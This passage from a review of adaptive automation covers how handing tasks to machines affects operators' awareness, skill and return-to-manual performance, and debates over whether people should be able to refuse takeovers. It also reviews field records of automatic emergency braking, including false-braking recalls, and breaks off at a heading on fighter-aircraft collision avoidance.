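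The workload result is the weakest. The published text gives a p-value of 0.05, but the twelve correlations in the underlying table give about 0.11, and workload rose sharply with automation in two of the experiments. Ranking also discards the size of an effect, so a significant delay of one second counts as much as a delay of one minute.

The losses seemed to grow when automation chose the action as well as analysing information. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep better track of the situation. They advise designers who worry about failures to keep the person partly involved in deciding and acting. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, so the −0.90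 is weak evidence for a design rule.

Evidence from driving suggests that how much situation awareness people lose under automation depends on what they do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who turn to other tasks are less aware of the situation under either kind of automation than when driving manually. Because a takeover is meant to free attention, designers of a system that will later return the task have reason to consider how people use that attention.

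### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied the moment of failure more closely in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three 30-minute periods. The students had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude.

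Half of the students had the lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. They had to judge which pairs would come too close and then change an aircraft's altitude. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, instructing one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to notice and resolve.

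Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve a missed conflict, a moderate effect (0.46 standard deviations). An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required separation. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. Students with the lower degree of automation intervened more often when no conflict existed.

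Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the ratings before a failure predicted how students dealt with it. Across both groups:

- a one-point rise in workload above a student's own average cut the odds of resolving the missed conflict by a factor of 1.75;
- a one-point rise in fatigue cut them by a factor of 1.40;
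- a one-point rise in trust increased them by a factor of 1.36.

A student who would normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% with one extra point of workload. None of the ratings predicted speed when the groups were combined.

The workload result is a problem for adaptive automation because high workload is the most common reason for a machine to take over, yet people under high workload were also more likely to miss the machine's failures. A system that takes over work when people are overloaded may therefore rely on them to catch its errors when they are least able to.

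The trust result is harder to apply. In a 2022 study by the same group, students became slower to step in after their trust had risen, but only with the higher degree of automation. In the 2025 study, rising trust had no effect with that degree of automation and was associated with better accuracy with the lower degree. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better understanding of what the automation can do. An earlier finding about fatigue also failed to replicate, and workload, which had predicted nothing in 2022, was predictive in 2025. A rise in trust alone is therefore not enough reason for a system to treat someone as unfit to take the task back. Self-ratings would also be impractical in most control rooms, and the participants were students rather than controllers.

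### Skills that fade without use

Experiments that last a few hours can detect a loss of awareness but not the slow loss of skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic argument about both, drawing mainly on chemical plants and similar processes. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, especially the sense of when and how far to adjust a control, so an expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may control the process like a beginner.

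If the process starts to swing after such an operator takes back control, they cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or they have misjudged their own adjustment, and correcting the swings adds to their work. Something has usually gone wrong already when the automation hands back control. Bainbridge concludes that the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point, but automation tends to erode their skill and add to their workload.

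Knowledge fades as well, because people recall quickly only what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

People lose awareness much faster, but they also regain it much faster. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind its current state and what they plan to do next. Bainbridge reports that some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this awareness. Someone who receives a task without warning has to act without it.

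Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If that is unattainable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the plant.

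The paper presents an argument but does not measure how fast skills decay. The 1996 monitoring experiment gives some support to periodic manual work, since people noticed more automation failures after doing the job themselves for ten minutes. But it measured attention over an afternoon, so it does not show how much practice would maintain a skill for a year.

### Objections to levels

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to dividing tasks between people and machines at all. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list.) Because automation changes the work itself, they consider it more useful to ask how to make people and machines work well together.

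Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it, and they judge an allocation first by its effects on workload, awareness, complacency and skill. The disagreement is over whether anyone can predict those effects from the level and stage of automation. The objection matters for takeovers because many allocation rules treat a person's accuracy as fixed. A rule might compare a person's 80% accuracy with a machine's 90%, but the 80% was measured while the person was doing the task regularly and may fall once they stop.

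#### The nuclear plant experiment

A second criticism is that the evidence for the trade-off comes from simple laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In one of those four, the participants were military personnel outside their own field. Of the other three, only a study of air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

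*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked manually in one condition and with a computer system at three degrees of automation in the others. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, their situation awareness rose with automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

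Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The automation never failed. A valve in the plant did, and the system that helped crews through the procedures went on working.
- The test of awareness asked which measurements mattered in a given situation, and not what their current values were.
- The operators' own ratings of feeling "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern.
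- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.
- It did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

The first objection is the most damaging. A good assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but we can infer little from that about how a crew copes when the assistant itself has just given the wrong instruction. The small sample could explain a failure to find effects, but not a rise in awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), while Wickens and colleagues concede that how far the effect extends to complex work is still an open question.

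Other evidence from complex settings is mixed. Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation* found that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. It also suggests that a middle level might bring much of the benefit at lower cost. These results support the prediction about workload, but give no sign that high automation becomes a burden during disruptions.

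Generative AI is further removed from the conditions tested in the original experiments. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that these systems automate all four stages at once, for untrained users, across an unlimited range of tasks. The trade-off might persist, grow or take another form with such systems, but nobody has the data to tell yet.

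#### Levels in practice

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels help designers. They cite a US aviation report on several airlines that had written policies around a strict ladder of automation levels. With experience, some dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways that do not form a single order. In one anecdote from a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody did. The best-known scale for cars, the six levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE, excludes automatic emergency braking in its 2016 edition, although this is the clearest case of a machine taking control.

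Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues would instead start from the interdependence between person and machine. Even when a machine does most of a job, the person may need to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. A level on a scale doesn't specify how to meet any of these needs. Two systems could both brake at level 7, but if one shows the driver the obstacle it has detected and the other only stops the car, the first driver is much better prepared to take over the next decision.

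*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the framework, arguing that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. Slides from NASA add that transparency supports awareness and can reduce the extra harm when highly automated systems fail. On that view, the two approaches complement each other. The level and stage of automation show roughly where a person is likely to lose track of the task, and an analysis of interdependence shows what information would help them keep track. The four stages are also useful as a checklist of what a takeover could leave to the person.

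### How long to keep the task, and how to return it

If a takeover reduces what a person can do afterwards, an allocation rule based only on the current case will make the machine take over too often. An invented example shows by how much.

Suppose an operator handles one case a minute. In quiet periods the operator gets 95% of cases right and the machine gets 90%. In busy spells the operator drops to 80%, while the machine stays at 90%. A rule that compares their accuracy case by case will give the task to the machine in every busy spell and return it to the operator as soon as the spell ends. If an operator who has been out of the loop is 15 percentage points less accurate than usual for the first ten minutes back, each takeover leads to an average of 1.5 extra errors.

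The machine could instead return the task gradually, working for ten more minutes after the spell ends while the operator studies the situation and prepares. The machine is five points less accurate than a prepared operator in quiet periods, so this adds 0.5 errors instead of 1.5.

| Length of busy spell | Errors avoided during the spell | Net saving, sudden return | Net saving, gradual return |
|---|---|---|---|
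| 5 minutes | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 20 minutes | 2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

If the machine returns the task suddenly, a takeover is worthwhile only if it lasts longer than 15 minutes, even though the machine is better at every case in that period. Returning the task gradually lowers the limit to five minutes. The switching model of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to each change of control, but here the penalty depends on how the machine returns the task.

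The gradual version works only if preparation restores the operator's awareness. The operators who came in before their shifts evidently thought it did, but passive watching may not be enough. A designer could return the stages one at a time, so that the operator first makes the decisions while the machine still carries them out, then takes over the actions too. Griffiths and colleagues list such stepwise transitions as a topic for future studies. The controls also have to match, unlike the off-centre steering wheel in Cabrall and colleagues' experiment.

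A machine that fails cannot return the task gradually. If it breaks down halfway through a ten-minute spell, it has avoided 0.5 errors, but the unprepared operator makes 1.5 extra errors over the next ten minutes, a net increase of 1.0 errors. A successful takeover with a gradual return avoids 0.5 errors, so taking over is worthwhile only if the chance of such a breakdown is below one in three. If errors after a breakdown are ten times as harmful as ordinary ones, the net harm of a breakdown equals that of 14.5 ordinary errors, and the limit falls to about one in thirty.

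Loss of skill does further harm that can't be seen in any single takeover. For example, an operator might face a hundred ten-minute busy spells in a year, five of them while the machine is out of service. If the machine takes over in all the others, the operator's accuracy in busy spells might fall from 80% to 70% for lack of practice, causing five more errors in the 50 cases the operator still has to handle. Leaving ten of the other spells to the operator would add five errors, because each takeover prevents a net 0.5 errors. If that much practice preserved the skill, it would prevent as many errors as it caused, and it would do more good than harm if errors are more harmful when the machine is down.

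An allocation rule that updates its estimates would instead favor takeovers more strongly, because the machine's advantage would grow from 10 percentage points to 20 as the operator's accuracy in busy spells fell to 70%.

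## Should the person be able to refuse or reverse a takeover?

An operator who can refuse a takeover can keep practising the task and can stop a machine that is about to make a mistake, but can also refuse help that would have prevented an accident. Researchers disagree about which risk matters more, and therefore about who should have final authority.

### The dispute over final authority

Human-centred automation, an approach that Charles Billings set out for aviation, gives final authority to the person. In Inagaki's summary, people must be in command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Inagaki also accepts the practical argument that a machine can assess the situation incorrectly. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which government, industry and universities have run since 1991, based its guidelines on the same principle. Under these, a driver assistance system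 should act in line with the driver's intent, and the driver should be able to override it while it is working.

Inagaki and Sheridan think the principle that the person should have final authority holds in some contexts but not others. A driver may miss or misjudge a hazard, or may understand the situation perfectly but have too little time to act. They ask whether a machine that detects a dangerous manoeuvre should stand by, assuming the driver must have a good reason for it. They also question the argument from responsibility, because it makes little sense to blame a driver for an accident that left no time to react merely because the driver formally held all the authority.

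Both sides would leave the person in charge when there is time to think, so they mainly disagree about emergencies. Even in an emergency, a machine can correctly detect a danger and still be wrong to intervene. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), considers a car that locks its steering because another vehicle is approaching in the next lane. The lock works well if the machine's judgment is never wrong, but the vehicle ahead might be a full petrol tanker that suddenly brakes, leaving the driver too little room to stop. Swerving into the next lane could then be less dangerous than staying put, and the lock would prevent it.

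### What drivers accept

Drivers may also reject a takeover that keeps them safe. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings with automatic safety actions in a driving simulator. Both prevented accidents, but how well drivers accepted them depended on the situation. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

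Ten students drove at about 80 kilometres per hour while answering a simple sum every three seconds, which made them less aware of the traffic. In one scenario, their lane was closed ahead, and a faster car was in their blind spot as they prepared to move over. The automatic action cancelled their steering and kept the car in its lane. In another, a car cut in front of them and slowed sharply, and the automatic action was braking. Each student went through each scenario twice with each kind of support.

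| Crashes in 20 encounters | No support | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cutting in | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The students rated the steering block about as effective as the warning but significantly less acceptable. They rated automatic braking and the braking warning about equally on both measures. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

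The students disliked the steering block even though the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver in these experiments, and they would probably like a block that was sometimes wrong even less. Their acceptance of automatic braking is weaker evidence about real cars, whose brakes sometimes act without cause. The numbers are also small. Everyone drove without support first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The steering block did not prevent more crashes than the warning did, so there is no evidence here that students who preferred the warning were giving up any safety.

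Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, compared a warning with soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but still lets drivers turn it. Both helped, but the warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and soft protection could be less effective when uncertain drivers drew the wrong conclusion about what was happening.

### Voluntary and forced handoffs

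The most direct test of consent comes from the US Army. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four computer tasks at once. They responded to warning lights, tuned radios when they heard their callsign, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel levels. Automation could do any of these tasks, scoring about 85% on the tracking task and about 80% on the others.

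A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system chose the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system chose a task to return. Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, which combined two ways of changing control with two displays:

- In *voluntary* sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the pilot decided. In *forced* sessions, the system made the change itself, and the pilot could neither refuse it nor reverse it.
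- In *transparent* sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let pilots adjust to some extent how the system made its decisions. In *opaque* sessions, pilots saw only the switches.

Vogl and colleagues assessed pilots' workload, situation awareness and trust by combining several measures of each. Whether the handoff was voluntary affected awareness (p < 0.001) and trust (p = 0.002) but had no significant overall effect on workload (p = 0.205). Whether the display was transparent or opaque affected workload (p = 0.002) and awareness (p = 0.005) but not trust (p = 0.098). They conclude that voluntary handoffs preserved pilots' comprehension and improved the calibration of their trust, that transparent displays raised workload, and that the best combination was voluntary handoffs with an opaque display.

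The table gives averages for some of the individual measures. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of several scores for their analysis, but the table shows them in their original direction.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
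| Projection, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

The benefit for comprehension is large and appears with both displays, but part of it may come from the test. One sample question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who had operated the switches themselves would naturally remember this better. Pilots were significantly worse at perceiving the current state of the tasks when handoffs were voluntary. The improvement on the radio task is stronger evidence of a benefit because it is a difference in performance.

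The finding on trust is based mostly on where pilots looked. They spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had agreed to automate it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But the automation scored only about 80%, so watching it less could equally indicate over-trust. Pilots in forced sessions also had a reason to keep watching, since the task could come back to them at any moment. The trust questionnaires showed no significant difference.

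The conclusion that transparent displays raised workload is doubtful, because Vogl and colleagues' account of their results contradicts their published averages. They report that the extra panel worsened multitasking, monitoring and projection (the ability to anticipate what comes next), but the averages show higher multitasking efficiency, slightly better monitoring and better projection with the panel. Pilots rated their workload almost the same in all four conditions, although the displays evidently differed in their effects.

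The experiment has other limits as evidence about takeovers:

- Modelled workload triggered the changes, and the system did not estimate trust. A pilot who refused help was not disputing a judgment about their own attitude.
- The model knew which tasks were coming because they were in the scenario file. A real system would make more mistakes about when to act.
- Nothing in the simulation could injure anyone, and pilots had time to consider each suggestion. This leaves Inagaki and Sheridan's case for emergencies untested.
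- The forced sessions removed both the power to refuse and the power to reverse, so the results cannot show which of these matters more.

Vogl and colleagues would let the system take over without the pilot's consent only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision. The system would have to explain clearly why it took over and give the pilot a quick way to resume control.

### Adaptable automation and delegation

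The Army study is also close to a direct comparison of adaptable and adaptive automation, because pilots made the final decision in voluntary sessions and the machine made it in forced ones. The results for comprehension and radio performance favoured adaptable automation. But the system still suggested each change, so pilots did not have to notice for themselves that they needed help, and they might have done worse without those prompts.

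Adaptable automation lets people decide when to practise a skill and when to rest, without a machine having to infer their state of mind. It may also spare people the strain that Jürgen Sauer and colleagues sometimes found when automation responded to poor performance.

The main weakness of letting people decide is that they may be bad judges of when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. Choosing also adds to the load on people who are already busy, an objection that Rouse raised early on and Vogl and colleagues repeated in their 2024 review.

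A combination can avoid some of these problems. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), which is about people who control groups of robots, proposes that the person should normally choose the level of autonomy, but that the machine may change it in special circumstances such as a hard time limit. The paper doesn't settle exactly when the machine's authority should begin. A fixed threshold, such as two seconds to impact, is easy to explain but will sometimes be wrong. If the machine estimates the threshold itself, it has some control over its own authority.

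A person can decide beforehand which actions to delegate to the machine. For example, a driver might authorise the car to brake in an emergency but not to steer, or a pilot might authorise the computer to continue a takeoff once it is too late to stop. The machine can then act at once, with consent given when the person had time to think. This answers much of the objection about time, but only if the person actually made the choice and foresaw the situation. A driver who never opened the settings menu has not really delegated anything, and one who authorised automatic braking on dry roads has not necessarily accepted it on ice.

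### Responsibility after a takeover

The law was long based on the assumption that a driver would always be in control. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires that every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that automatic braking would not be permissible if the human must always be in control. A warning would still be permissible because it leaves the driver in control.

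Two later amendments relaxed the rules. The first, in force since 2016, accepts systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international technical regulations. It accepts other systems only if the driver can override them or switch them off. The second, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use, if the system complies with the country's technical and operating rules. Who must pay for a crash still depends on national law.

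A person can also be formally in charge and contribute very little. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure this contribution as

H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the system's output. H(X) measures how uncertain an observer is about the person's choice, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain the observer remains after seeing the system's output. The person's share is 0 if they always follow the system and 1 if their choices are unrelated to its output. If the person and the system each accept half of all items and agree on 90% of them, the person's share is 47%. If they agree on 99%, it falls to 8%.

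In an experiment by Douer and Meyer, 60 students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed them the classification made by a classifier that was right either 69% or 87% of the time. Douer and Meyer also varied the students' own ability by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. They compared each group's share of responsibility with the share it would have had if it had used the classifier as well as possible.

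| Student's own ability | Classifier | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with low ability kept far more influence over the accurate classifier's decisions than they should have. They distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the classifier did alone, so having a real final say made their results worse than if they had followed it every time. If they had used the classifier ideally, they would have approved nearly everything it suggested, and a manager who held them fully responsible would be blaming them for decisions that were 88% determined by the classifier.

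The measure covers only a person's unique causal contribution, not moral or legal responsibility. A doctor who works through every case independently and is always right would score 0 beside a perfect program, because the two would always agree. Someone who overrules the program at random would score highly. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which introduced the measure and applied it to autonomous weapons, assumes that both parties' abilities are stable and fully known, and does not account for time.

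A fair account of an accident after a takeover has to include decisions made before the final moment. When a car brakes and ignores the driver, the driver's choice at that moment has no effect, so a measure confined to that moment puts the driver's share of responsibility at zero. It leaves out that the driver may have been reading a message for the previous ten seconds, and that the designer decided years earlier that the driver could not override the brakes.

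### Comparing override designs

Designs for refusal and reversal differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing, and each leaves a different failure open.

| Design | If the person does nothing | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The person keeps the task | An inattentive person gets no help, and a hurried one approves without checking |
| Timed veto | The machine takes over | An inattentive person lets a mistaken takeover proceed |
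| Soft resistance | The machine's action stands | A mistaken person pushes through it |
| No override | The machine's action stands | Nobody can correct the machine |
| Undo afterwards | The machine's action stands | Some harm cannot be undone, and some errors go unnoticed |

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, tested approval and a timed veto with 40 drivers in a simulator. The car was driving itself and had slowed to 20 kilometres per hour behind a traffic jam, while the next lane was moving at 60. With approval, the car overtook only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds, and with the veto, it overtook unless the driver did so.

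With the approval design, 36 drivers consented, 11 of them without checking the mirror. With the veto design, 15 drivers cancelled the manoeuvre and 25 let it proceed, six of them without checking. Requiring an active decision did not ensure that drivers looked. Nine of the 15 who cancelled then overtook by hand, so many of them seem to have objected to the machine's timing or control rather than to overtaking itself.

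Drivers said six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel, and they rated the veto design lowest for trust. Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted and accepted the approval design more than the veto design, but the differences between the two were not significant in their pairwise tests. Approval did not make the manoeuvre safer either. Nobody crashed, but the average gap to vehicles in the next lane was about half a second under both designs, well below the recommended three seconds. The scenario was not an emergency, and drivers usually have far less than six seconds to avoid a collision.

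Undo suits tasks where a person can notice and correct a mistake before it causes harm. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when a patient takes them. One asks for confirmation before it records a dose, one records it automatically but lets the patient undo the entry, and one does everything with minimal involvement from the patient. A patient who doesn't notice a wrong entry in time may take a second dose or miss one, so even a reversible action needs a visible record.

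When a takeover cannot wait for the person's answer, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine act first and the person take back control afterward. Soft resistance works this way, and they think the same approach could limit the harm from mistaken automatic braking. Inagaki and Itoh suggest having the machine announce its action as it begins, so that the driver is less surprised. This would also help the driver decide whether to override, if there is enough time.

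Refusal is harder to handle when under-trust triggers the takeover, because people who distrust the system are the most likely to refuse. Requiring their consent will often prevent the system from helping when their distrust is mistaken, but overriding their refusal removes the main safeguard when their distrust is justified. If the system also counted each refusal as further evidence of under-trust, people could lose the task for correctly rejecting a bad takeover.

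Whether to allow refusal depends on how often takeovers are good and how well people can tell good ones from bad ones. In an invented example, people refuse 30% of good takeovers and 70% of bad ones.

| Share of takeovers that are right | Good takeovers refused, per 100 | Bad takeovers refused, per 100 | Refusal is worth allowing if a bad takeover does more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 times the harm of a missed good one |
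| 80% | 24 | 14 | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 18 | 28 | 0.64 times |

If people refused good and bad takeovers equally often, the limit in the middle row would rise from 1.7 to 4, so information that helps them tell the two apart makes an override more valuable. The machine's accuracy matters even more. If a bad takeover did twice as much harm as a missed good one, designers who estimated the machine's accuracy at 95% might reasonably remove the override. But if the true figure were 60%, the override would have prevented about three times as much harm as it caused.

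## How have systems that already take over performed?

Whether people should be able to refuse a takeover depends partly on how often takeovers are right, and the best evidence on that comes from systems in daily use. The cars and aircraft described here estimate danger, and the screening programs estimate how suspicious an X-ray is, but none of these systems estimates whether a person trusts it appropriately. Their records are therefore evidence about takeovers in general, and only indirectly about takeovers triggered by distrust.

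### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking brakes for a driver who hasn't braked and adds force for one who is braking too gently, according to *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule proposal from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The car estimates how close a crash is and measures how the driver is using the pedal. It has no information about why a driver isn't braking, so it responds the same way to a driver who is looking at a phone and one who disbelieves the alarm. In most cars the driver can override the brakes by pressing the accelerator or steering, but there is seldom time to decide to do so.

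The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers match their records of each car's equipment with police crash reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in 2015 to 2017 models and by 52% in 2021 to 2023 models. NHTSA's *PARTS* gives more recent figures of 49% overall and 55% for crashes that cause moderate or worse injuries. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* finds nearly 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes for the newest models.

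These comparisons between cars were not randomised, so the better-equipped cars might have crashed less because people drove them less. PARTS checked this using the mileage of individual vehicles and found almost the same reduction, 50%. MITRE points out that the 2025 study recorded whether a car left the factory with the braking system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched it off, the system prevents more crashes when it is on than the study estimated.

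A 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is a rare field comparison of a warning with a takeover. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the car ahead 27% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, and cars with both did so 50% less often. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the ratio of these two figures is the share of warned drivers who respond in time, which would be about 54%. This estimate is rough because the two groups of cars also had different sensors and owners, but it suggests that warnings work and that adding automatic braking nearly doubles their benefit.

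Automatic emergency braking is much less effective outside the situation engineers first built it for. MITRE reports only a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes tests of four 2026 models by AAA, the American motoring association. The cars avoided collisions in standard intersection tests, but three of the four hit a vehicle that turned into their path.

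#### Braking for nothing

Regulators have much less complete data on false braking than on crashes, because they learn of false braking mainly through complaints. NHTSA's *Forward Collision Avoidance System May Activate Brakes Unexpectedly* (2026) announces the recall of 421,078 Hyundais. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Hyundai had received 376 reports of the problem, including four in which another car hit the braking Hyundai from behind. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) opened the second stage of an investigation into two Honda models. Carrier Management (2024) reported a separate investigation covering about 3 million other Hondas.

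| Vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes | Reports per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421,078 Hyundais | 376 | 0.9 | 4 | 94 |
| 295,125 Hondas | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 158 |
| About 3 million Hondas | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | 61 |

The table is better evidence that false braking sometimes causes crashes than of how often it does. In the complaints, there was one crash for every 61 to 158 false brakings, well above the rate of one in 350 at which braking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier illustration, if those crashes were as bad as the ones it prevented. But drivers who have crashed are far more likely to complain than drivers who were only startled, so the true rate must be lower, by an unknown amount. The illustration also assumed very rare hazards and a particular response to warnings.

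The fault in the Hyundais was in the threshold for braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, which contains Hyundai's account, states that the company had tuned the camera software conservatively, so it could brake earlier than the driver expected. The resulting interventions were often unnecessary in Lees and Lee's sense, rather than random errors.

The Honda complaints are different because the drivers say that nothing was in the way. Many said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called the braking normal. Honda replied that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. Honda may be right about some of them, but a driver who saw an empty road had evidence that the car's sensors did not supply. A manufacturer that attributes such complaints to misunderstanding makes the same error as a machine that classifies justified distrust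 as under-trust.

Recalls also take a long time to work. General Motors began notifying the owners of 55,755 vehicles with a similar fault in April 2024. Two years later, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026), dealers had repaired 51,920 of them, leaving about 7% unrepaired.

#### The American rule

Nearly all new American cars have automatic braking because of a voluntary pledge, but the pledge set a low standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 carmakers who made the pledge in 2016 have met its last target. A system meets the standard if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better.

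A binding federal standard from 2024 is far more demanding. Its main requirements are that new cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers have challenged it in court, and the case is on hold.

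Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), the regulator proposes to move that deadline to September 2031. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the change final.

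The higher speeds are hard because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph but 48 metres from 62 mph, so the software must start braking when the obstacle is six times as far away. At that distance the camera image contains less detail, and an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. A rule that requires complete avoidance at higher speeds therefore leads designers to make cars brake earlier, which is what Hyundai's recall was about. Better sensors can ease that trade-off, and two more years may help manufacturers develop them, but the delay also means that cars with weak systems will be sold for longer.

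### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

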